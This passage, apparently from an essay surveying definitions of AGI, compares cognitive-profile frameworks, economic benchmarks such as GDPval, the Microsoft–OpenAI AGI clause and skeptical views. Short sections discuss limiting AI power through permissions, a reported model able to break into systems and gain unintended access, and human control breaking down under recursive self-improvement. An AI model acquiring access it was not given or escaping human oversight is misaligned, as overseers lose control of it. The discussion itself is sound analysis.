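- Metacognition, which monitors and controls one's own thinking.
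- Executive functions, which include planning, inhibition and switching between ways of thinking.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic eight. Learning is one of ten faculties here, whereas Chollet treats it as the whole of intelligence. A system that learned poorly would still have a gap in its profile, even if it did well on the other faculties.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because they consider it only partly cognitive, since it also depends on hardware and networks. They would instead measure it across all the tasks. Under the 2025 framework, GPT-5 lost 43 points, seven of them for speed.

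Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions should be private, an independent party should check the results, and some tasks should be easy for people but hard for machines.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They should get the same instructions, answer in the same format and have access to the same tools.
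3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

The result is a profile with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations, but they don't specify what profile would make a system AGI.

It is harder to be above the median on all ten faculties than on one. If the faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The proportion is higher because the faculties are correlated in people. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, it would be about one person in 11. A machine with this profile would therefore be considerably more rounded than a typical adult.

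Burnell and colleagues have so far published profiles only for hypothetical systems. They report large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and say they are working with academics to fill them.

Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools and modules, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. A built-in memory would presumably count, even if it only saved notes and fed them back to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to treat such notes as a contortion. The same model could therefore have a serious memory problem under Hendrycks's framework and a much smaller one under Burnell's, much as Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 depended on its harness. Burnell and colleagues concede this drawback, which they compare to deciding that people become more intelligent when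 handed a calculator.

### Nine perfect scores and a zero

A machine that scores 100% in nine of the ten domains and zero in long-term memory storage has an arithmetic mean of 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost exactly this example to warn that their own total score can mislead, and they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores alongside it.

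Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a total should penalize such gaps, because a severe weakness in one ability can hold back the others, and strengths elsewhere can't make up for it. Reasoning, for example, depends on working memory. The proposal uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

AGI_p = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

The s values are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls toward 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* between −1 and 1, so that the final score doesn't depend on any single choice of *p*.

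The table shows these averages for the imaginary machine, along with Fourati's results for the two real models. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 58% here, apparently because Fourati used an earlier version of the scores.

| Average | Nine at 100%, one at zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90% | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric, with Fourati's floor | 25% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic, with Fourati's floor | 0% | 0% | 0% |
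| Fourati's combined score | 38% | 7% | 24% |

Fourati replaces every zero score with one millionth, which keeps the geometric means of the imaginary machine and GPT-5 from being zero. Fourati describes this floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but few memory tests could reliably distinguish a score of 1% from zero. Raising the floor to 1% would make a large difference, giving GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 39%.

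Fourati also points out that the combined score of 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another setting. This is weak support, because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles. An easier benchmark would have matched the arithmetic mean better.

Any average that falls sharply when one score is zero also depends on where researchers draw the lines between domains. Hendrycks and colleagues separate storing long-term memories from retrieving them, while Burnell and colleagues treat both as one faculty. Merging the two domains in the December 2025 scores would give GPT-5 20% for long-term memory and leave it with no zeros. Its geometric mean over the nine remaining domains would be about 54% instead of zero, though the model's abilities would be the same.

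The same problem exists inside each domain. GPT-5 scores 70% for on-the-spot reasoning despite scoring zero for adaptation, one of the narrower abilities in that domain. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of those abilities would reduce the 70% to 19%, or to 5% if they all had equal weight.

Other proposals set minimum requirements instead of averaging scores. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system on each family of abilities by its worst result on any set of tests for that family. The system reaches a level only if it passes in every family. A machine with nine perfect scores and a failing score for memory would stay at the lowest level until its memory improved. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) likewise sets separate numerical thresholds. Both papers also require self-improvement at the higher levels, which goes well beyond matching the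 range of human abilities.

Few people would say that someone with severe amnesia has no intelligence, so a total of zero for the imaginary machine seems as misleading as 90%. The choice of average affects how far a system appears to be from AGI, and so affects claims that a model is "halfway to AGI". It does not affect whether a system qualifies as AGI under this definition, because Hendrycks and colleagues put the threshold at 100%, and every average in the table gives 100% only if all ten domain scores are 100%.

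The choice of weights raises a similar difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 66%, while doubling those of the three memory domains instead would lower it to 50%.

The domains aren't quite equal in practice, because some abilities count in more than one of them. A model that can't process images or sound loses the 20 points for visual and auditory processing, and another 8 of the 10 for working memory. GPT-4 scored none of these 28 points. Changing the weights doesn't affect whether a system has reached 100%, as long as every domain has some weight.

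### Human tests in machines

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists established what their tests measure by studying people, and the same tests may measure something else in a machine.

GPT-4 scored zero for recognizing letters and full marks for writing, which would be very strange in a person. Language models take in text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so a question about one missing letter tests how the model receives text as much as it tests literacy. GPT-4 also got full marks for working memory with text, although Hendrycks and colleagues partly attribute its weak proofreading to imprecise working memory. Testing with short lists evidently didn't reveal a limitation that appeared with longer documents.

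Morris and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2023, writing that researchers could borrow tests from psychology but would first have to check whether these suit machines, since many may not. Burnell and colleagues list poor construct validity as a source of uncertainty and recommend using several tasks of different kinds for each faculty. They also expect that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines, and that machines will have some processes that people lack.

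The objection is weaker against a framework that measures only what a system can accomplish. If a machine can remember a conversation from last week, it doesn't matter whether it remembers the way people do. But the test results must still predict how the machine will do on other tasks that require memory, and researchers would need to check this for each new kind of system. The objection is more serious for Hendrycks and colleagues, who say they are testing the underlying abilities that people have.

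A test may also leave something out. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a bad definition of agi*, describes a model that made a change as requested and then, when asked whether the change was a good idea, replied that it absolutely wasn't. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives a customer exactly the haircut they asked for and then says it looks awful. The author thinks language models lack something most people have, but finds it hard to say what.

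Evaluators can only test for an ability that someone can describe. Mentioning serious doubts before acting is specific enough to test, because an evaluator could check whether a system does it. It would fit under metacognition, which Burnell and colleagues include but Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat as a separate domain.

### Practice and leaked questions

Once test questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes raise their models' scores by training on material very similar or identical to the tests. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions or write new ones that test the same ability. A model that has learned calculus should still solve a problem when its numbers change, but one that has memorized the solution may not.

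Burnell and colleagues prefer private questions with independent checks, and they consider existing benchmarks inadequate partly because so many are public. But ARC Prize found that even when questions are private, developers can invent similar problems and train on those.

The breadth definition allows this kind of practice if it produces the ability and not just success on the test, but it may not be possible to tell the two apart from a score. A model trained on millions of card-sorting games would probably do well on the Wisconsin test. It might still fail to notice an unstated rule in an office, such as which clients expect a phone call instead of an email. Burnell and colleagues' advice to vary the structure and format of the tasks would make this kind of preparation harder, but a developer with enough computing power could train a model on many formats.

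## General intelligence as the ability to replace human work

Supporters of the economic definition judge AI systems by the human work they could take over, whatever abilities that work requires. The most direct way to test whether a machine can do office work is to give it an office job. The blog essay *Beyond the Turing Test* replaces the question of whether an AI can think with whether it can "hold down a job".

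Paid work has advantages as a measure of general intelligence. It is more varied than any benchmark, and someone other than the researcher has already decided what it is worth. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose how many points to give working memory, and Chollet left the value of each task to the evaluator. Competence at work is also hard to fake, because a client will send back a broken spreadsheet however well its maker did on an arithmetic test. Finally, many people who ask when AGI will come mainly want to know what will happen to their jobs.

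However, the price of work is a poor guide to how difficult or useful it is. Wages depend partly on how many people can do a job. Parents who look after their own children add nothing to the total, even though a nanny would be paid for the same work.

### From the employment test to OpenAI's charter

Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" in his 2005 paper *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. In lecture slides, he presented the test alongside Turing's and listed sample occupations, including receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, as well as physical jobs such as hotel cleaner and roofer's helper.

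*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the employment test with two others. The coffee test comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's prediction that nobody would ever build a robot able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In Goertzel's "robot college student test", a robot has to enroll at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and get a degree. MIRI considers the employment test the most demanding of the three, which seems right, since people with degrees do only some of the world's jobs.

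Nilsson argued that engineers should pass his test by building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each one. Like the skill-acquisition definition, his proposal required the machine to be able to learn.

OpenAI's 2018 charter does not include that requirement. It defines AGI only as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, which the OpenAI co-founder gave to two subcommittees of the US Congress, repeats the definition word for word.

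The charter is stricter than Nilsson's standard because its systems must outperform people, not just do the job acceptably. It is also more lenient, because outperforming them at "most" work is enough. The charter measures work by its value, whereas Nilsson counted jobs. It doesn't specify whether "outperform" refers to quality, speed or cost.

OpenAI (2019) described AGI differently when it announced its partnership with Microsoft. It wrote that an AGI would master a field "to the world-expert level" and would master more fields than any one person, like a tool that combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. This is closer to the breadth definition, with a very high threshold. Most paid work doesn't require Curie's level of ability, so a system could meet the charter's definition and fall well short of this one. A system with the skills of all three might also fail to meet the charter's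 definition, because it might be unable to do physical work such as cleaning hotel rooms.

### Transformative AI

The economic definition is easy to confuse with "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy defined in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, suggested a similar measure in a 2025 podcast, saying that the real benchmark was economic growth of 10% a year.

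Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whereas the charter's definition is based on what a system can do. A system that only sped up scientific research might transform the economy without being able to do most jobs. Another system might be able to do most jobs but cost more to run than the workers it could replace. It would change very little but still satisfy the charter's definition, at least if "outperform" refers to quality.

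Under Karnofsky's definition, nobody can be sure that a system qualifies until its effects have occurred. Researchers could in principle test whether a system meets the charter's definition before anyone deploys it, if they can agree on what counts as "most economically valuable work".

### What "most work" means

Suppose an economy pays 100 units in wages, 60 for cognitive work and 40 for physical work. An AI system outperforms people at cognitive work that earns 45 of those units, but at none of the physical work. Measured by wages, it outperforms people at less than half of all work (45%) but at most cognitive work (75%).

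The charter does not exclude physical work, so on a literal reading this system is not AGI. It qualifies under the narrower meaning Mitchell described, in which AGI covers what a person can do at a computer.

In this economy, excluding physical work affects whether a system qualifies only if it does more than 30 and no more than 50 of the cognitive units. A system that does 30 or fewer fails either way, and one that does more than 50 outperforms people at most work even when physical work is counted. But if physical work earned more than half of all wages, no system without a body could qualify on the literal reading. The same software might therefore be AGI in a country with an economy based on banking but not in one with an economy based on farming.

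The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. Suppose 40 people do the cognitive work and earn 1.5 units each, while 60 people do the physical work and earn two-thirds of a unit each. Suppose also that the economy contains 300 kinds of task, 200 of them cognitive, and that the system is better than people at 170.

| What the evaluator counts | AI does better | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
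| Wages for all work | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| Wages for cognitive work | 45 | 60 | 75% |
| Kinds of task | 170 | 300 | 57% |
| Whole jobs, if AI does all of some cognitive jobs | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Whole jobs, if AI does three-quarters of every cognitive job | 0 | 100 | 0% |

Counting kinds of task gives a rare task as much weight as a common one, while counting whole jobs makes the result depend on how employers have divided the work. Suppose a system can do 45 units of work. If those units make up the entire work of 30 people, the system could replace all 30. If they are spread evenly over 40 jobs that also include work the system can't do, each of those jobs still needs a person.

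Measuring work by wages has a further problem, because wages can fall once machines do the work. If competition among AI companies lowers the price of the automated work from 45 units to 5, while the economy still pays 15 for the remaining cognitive work and 40 for physical work, the system's share of all work by value drops from 45% to about 8%, and its share of cognitive work from 75% to 25%. By this measure, the system would no longer do most cognitive work, although it does the same tasks as before.

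An evaluator can avoid this by using prices from before automation, but a fixed list of work goes out of date. As machines take over old tasks, people start paying each other for new ones, and testing a system against a list from 2018 would not show whether it could do those.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 use tasks taken from real jobs. Both leave out physical work, so even a perfect score would cover only cognitive work.

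In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. People in these occupations, such as lawyers, engineers and financial analysts, work mostly at a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or preparing a slide deck. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

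When the benchmark launched, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude is made by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so OpenAI probably did not design the benchmark to favor its own models. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

A score of 83% doesn't mean that the model could do 83% of these jobs, because each task comes with full instructions and the necessary files, and the model submits its work only once. Employees often have to find out what the client wants, notice when it changes and deal with complaints afterwards. The score also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. An accountant whose work is better than a colleague's nine times out of ten could still lose the job if the tenth tax return were badly wrong.

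*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, comes closer to testing replacement. It consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. The average project took about 29 hours and cost about $630. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use software and work through many steps, received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

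Manus, the best agent at the launch, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts and obviously poor work.

Within a few weeks of each other, results on one benchmark suggested that AI was close to matching professionals, and results on the other suggested that it could do almost none of their work. The second benchmark's freelance projects were several times longer, and many required pictures, sound or three-dimensional models, which were harder for language models than documents. AI agents have also improved a great deal since, so the 2.5% only reflects their performance in October 2025. The gap is still a good reason not to read either score as the share of work that AI can do.

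Even the freelance projects are unusually self-contained. The benchmark leaves out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, which takes up much of the day in many jobs. A system that did well on it could probably replace many freelancers, but the number of employees it could replace would depend on how much of their work is similarly self-contained.

### Evidence from workplaces

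Data from real workplaces cover parts of a job that benchmarks leave out, such as meetings and complaints. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. With the assistant, workers resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced workers improved the most, and the best workers hardly improved. The assistant suggested replies and people decided whether to use them, so the study measured how productive people are with AI and did not test whether AI could do the job alone.

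Studies of employment seem more relevant to replacement. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. The study ruled out average effects larger than about 1% on either measure two years after ChatGPT's release.

By contrast, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in American payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first version, 2025). The Danish study compared people who used chatbots with people who didn't, so it could easily miss an effect on people who were never hired. But higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may explain part of the American decline.

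Neither result measures what AI can do, because employment also depends on demand. Suppose ten people at a firm write 100 reports a month, and AI takes over half the work on each report. If customers still want 100 reports, the firm needs only five people. If lower prices lead customers to order 200, the firm still needs all ten, so employment doesn't change even though AI does half the work. Employers might also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, which would reduce employment before AI could do the jobs.

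### Ability without replacement

Critics of the economic definition object that adoption depends on law, cost and trust as well as ability. A country might require a licensed doctor to sign every diagnosis, however accurate the machine is. If the definition required a system to actually replace workers, a change in the licensing rules could make an unchanged system count as AGI.

The charter mostly avoids this objection because it uses the word "outperform" rather than "replace". Under that wording, the machine's diagnoses should count whether or not hospitals are allowed to use them. The wording works less well for services in which the human is part of the product. People who pay to hear a pianist, or who confess to a priest, may not want a machine, however skilled. An evaluator has to decide whether the machine fails at such work or the work lies outside the test.

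Cost is harder to separate from ability because the definition is about economic value. Astra needed fewer actions than people on ARC-AGI-3 but cost many times more per game than a human tester, so using it would not have saved money. AI prices tend to fall quickly, so including cost in the definition might only delay when a system meets it.

Replacement can also happen without human-level ability. In a contribution published by the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Washing machines, for example, replaced a great deal of human labor, although none can scrub a shirt the way a person does. Davis concludes that measurements of human-level ability may be irrelevant to predicting how useful a system will be. His argument counts against using human tests to forecast job losses, and it also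 means that job losses would not prove that a system can do what the workers did.

#### A collection of narrow tools

A company might build one program for translation, another for bookkeeping and hundreds more, until together they outperformed people at most work. In the invented economy, 45 tools that each did one unit of work would give the same 45% as a single system that did all 45 units.

The charter defines AGI as "systems", so a collection of programs might count. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the companies' 2019 contract instead requires "a highly autonomous system". That should exclude a set of unrelated programs, although a developer could put them behind one interface and call the result a system.

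Nilsson's requirement that people be able to teach the machine is a better answer. When a new kind of job appears, someone has to build another tool for the collection, whereas a general system could learn the job from whoever needs it done. Adding this requirement would make the economic definition partly a skill-acquisition definition. It may not be worth adding for a government planning for unemployment, because a narrow program can also put a bookkeeper out of work.

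### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI's definition first became part of a commercial agreement in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract defined AGI in the charter's words, except that it referred to a single system instead of several. It became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

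OpenAI said in 2023 that its six-member nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI*. Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms would not apply to any such system. The board would thus have applied a very imprecise definition to its own company's product, and its decision could have ended Microsoft's rights to that product.

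#### The profit test

The $100 billion profit test in the 2023 agreement was more precise. The Information reported in December 2024 that this sum was the maximum total profits OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

The figure was therefore meant to protect Microsoft from losing access to OpenAI's technology before it could generate those returns in full, not to estimate what a general intelligence would earn. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

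The Decoder describes the profit test as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. If both conditions applied, a very profitable narrow product would not have qualified. The test was also harder to check than a profit figure, because it concerned the ability to generate profits and so required a forecast of what the systems could earn.

#### The expert panel

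The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025. It still left OpenAI to declare AGI but required an independent expert panel to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use.

By then, Microsoft would have lost less from a declaration of AGI. Its license to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails". But its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on whether AGI had been reached.

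The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI said these limits were much higher than the computing power then used to train leading models.

The two chief executives had played down the concept. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before the new agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described it as almost inevitable that a theoretical debate would become a contractual dispute, because the agreement was so opaque and so much money was at stake.

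When OpenAI announced new funding and partners in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that the terms of their partnership had not changed. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same, but the companies changed the partnership's terms two months later.

#### The terms since April 2026

The amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 replaced conditions that depended on AGI with fixed dates and a limit on payments.

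| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is winding it down, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
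| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Continued | Ended |

Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but it says that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from this that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* explicitly reported that it had been removed. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the revised deal also removes the expert panel and any formal duty for OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI.

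A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Irish Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty" and no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider. The payments are reportedly 20% of what OpenAI earns from those products, and GeekWire, citing The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion.

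*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) describes a further revision in July, but the main change it reports, the loss of Microsoft's exclusive access, was already part of the April terms.

heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares OpenAI's new principles with its 2018 charter and reports that the company has also given AGI less weight in its public statements. The charter's definition of AGI had not changed when Willison checked it on the day the new terms came out, but Microsoft's license no longer depends on whether any system meets that definition.

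## The view that AGI is not a useful category

Some researchers would settle the dispute over definitions by dropping the term, though for different reasons. Gopnik and other psychologists doubt that general intelligence is a single thing that a definition could describe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, accept that a system might meet some definition of AGI but deny that anything in particular would follow. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the goal harms research, whatever AGI turns out to be. A reader can accept any one of these claims without the other two. LeCun and his co-authors, for example, reject the word "general" but still want a single goal for the field, superhuman adaptable intelligence.

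### Whether there is a general intelligence to define

Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, partly because some abilities trade off against each other, as learning and planning do in young children. If she is right, no mind can be the best at everything, and one mind can be called more intelligent than another only with respect to a particular ability. She told Scientific American that similar limits apply to machines, and called AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

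Lupyan questions what the tests measure. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and the basics of programming, which almost nobody could have done a few centuries ago. He doesn't conclude that they are more intelligent than adults of the past. People have accumulated more knowledge, and schools now teach skills for computing rather than for growing food.

The correlation between mental tests is well established, but it doesn't require a single underlying ability, or g. If people had 100 small, unrelated abilities that all mattered equally, and each test drew on 50 of them at random, any two tests would share about 25. People's scores on those two tests would then correlate at about 0.5, although nothing in their minds would correspond to g. Human minds may not work this way, but the correlation alone can't rule it out.

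Mitchell (2024) surveys the debate in the journal Science and contrasts AI researchers' view of intelligence with that of people who study human and animal minds. AI researchers often think of intelligence as an agent's success at optimizing for a goal, as Legg and Hutter did. On this view, intelligence is a quantity that engineers can increase, and some AI researchers expect a machine to increase its own by rewriting its software. Mitchell writes that most cognitive scientists see intelligence as a complex mix of general and specialized capabilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche, and would deny that it lies on a single scale. They also think that human intelligence depends on the body, the emotions and other people, and that it shapes people's goals as well as helping to achieve them.

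Mitchell infers that a machine with human-level intelligence might be unable to improve itself at will, just as people can't easily re-engineer their brains. People have become more capable together, through schools, libraries and computers. The comparison with brains is weak, because engineers can change a model's code and training far more easily than anyone can change a brain, and models now write much of that code.

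Mitchell is less skeptical than Gopnik and considers it an open question whether AGI is a coherent concept. She distrusts intuitions on both sides. Scholars once wrongly expected that playing chess well, translating or holding a conversation would require general human-level intelligence.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, say that it is "fundamentally misconceived" to treat language models mainly as intelligent agents. In their view, the models let people use information that other people have accumulated. Asking how intelligent such a model is would then be rather like asking how intelligent a library is.

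This description suits a chatbot that answers questions about history better than it suits Astra, which had to work out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games for itself. Farrell and colleagues could reply that Astra's general methods for exploring a game come from the human record. They probably do, but so does much of what people learn at school. Gopnik kept to her view in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an interview that Conversations with Tyler recorded in October 2025, and in a talk described by the Templeton Foundation, both before Astra.

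If intelligence has no single scale, this undermines Legg and Hutter's definition most, because it ranks every possible agent by one number. Burnell and colleagues' profiles avoid the problem because they give no total score. OpenAI's charter also avoids it, because comparing how well AI and humans do work doesn't depend on any theory of the mind.

### Whether anything happens at the threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay soon after OpenAI released o3 in the spring of 2025, when the economist Tyler Cowen and other commentators were calling the model AGI. If AGI is such a momentous milestone, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when someone has built it?

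They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The explosion made the Manhattan Project's success unmistakable, and the bomb changed world politics almost immediately. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable moment of success nor an immediate effect on the world, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not be "an actionable event" for businesses, governments or people working on safety.

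Their economic argument draws on earlier technologies. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganize, and governments had to adapt the law. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable mainly because the growth lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor explain this framework at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in which "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity.

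In their argument about danger, Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, the ability to solve a specified task, from power, the ability to change the environment. They find the two mixed together in a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but a system can order materials and direct experiments only if people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can control a system, however capable it becomes, by limiting what they let it do.

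However, some capabilities let a system gain power. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and break into well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Such a system could obtain access that nobody meant to give it. Limits on power would still help, but how well they worked would depend on the capability they are supposed to contain.

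Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can tell only in hindsight whether a system was AGI in the sense they care about. AGI matters to people because of its expected effects, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and the effects depend just as much on the system's environment. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a far more competent successor to o3 with the same design. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download and run a chess program, and it would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn a new skill on the job unless its developers updated it, and it would probably fail badly at many real tasks.

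They apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's charter. In their view, whether machines outperform people at most valuable work is a fact about the world, and testing it in a laboratory is a "category error". For example, they say an AI system can't do a medical researcher's job if society doesn't let it run large experiments on patients. But this example is about permission, which the charter's wording doesn't require. They have a stronger argument that no simulation of a job is realistic enough to measure ability, and the large gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supports it.

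Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration of AGI has no consequences for businesses became more accurate in April 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause from their agreement. After Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, a Fortune headline said that the market didn't care (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). That fits their claim, but investors may not have believed Huang, or may have already taken Astra's abilities into account.

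#### Recursive self-improvement

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that the effects of AI might be sudden if AI systems could speed up AI research without limit, with each generation building a better one. They recommended early warning systems for this recursive self-improvement, but said that definitions of AGI don't capture it because it could happen without AGI, and AGI without it.

The concession matters more after the evidence of November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a blog post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty" (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). On a simple reading, Anthropic would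 have progressed at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without that assistance.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic, which commissioned the report, redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Skeptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* also point out that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. A doubled rate of progress also falls short of the unlimited acceleration that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, so a company can evidently attach consequences to a threshold that isn't called AGI.

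Narayanan has refined his position but still holds it. In July 2026 he said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). In September, commenting on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads, he wrote that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task.

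He added that human control could break down in a fully closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without human involvement. He would rather regulate such a loop than superintelligence or the amount of computing power used. He has therefore named a threshold that matters, but it concerns how companies organize their research, and a system could meet any of the usual definitions of AGI without crossing it. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor still list the 2025 essay among their foundational work.

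### Whether AGI is a good goal for research

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sixteen researchers from universities, companies and nonprofit organizations. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for AI researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- Illusion of consensus. Researchers who share a word assume that they share a goal, so they don't discuss what the goal should be.
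- Supercharging bad science. A vague goal is hard to fail, and almost any result can count as progress toward it.
- Presuming value-neutrality. A definition can look purely technical while it takes a position on which abilities are worth having. Their examples include Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence.
- Goal lottery. Money, fashion or luck can make a goal popular without good reasons for pursuing it. They give the charter's emphasis on economic value as an example.
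- Generality debt. Developers who promise a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
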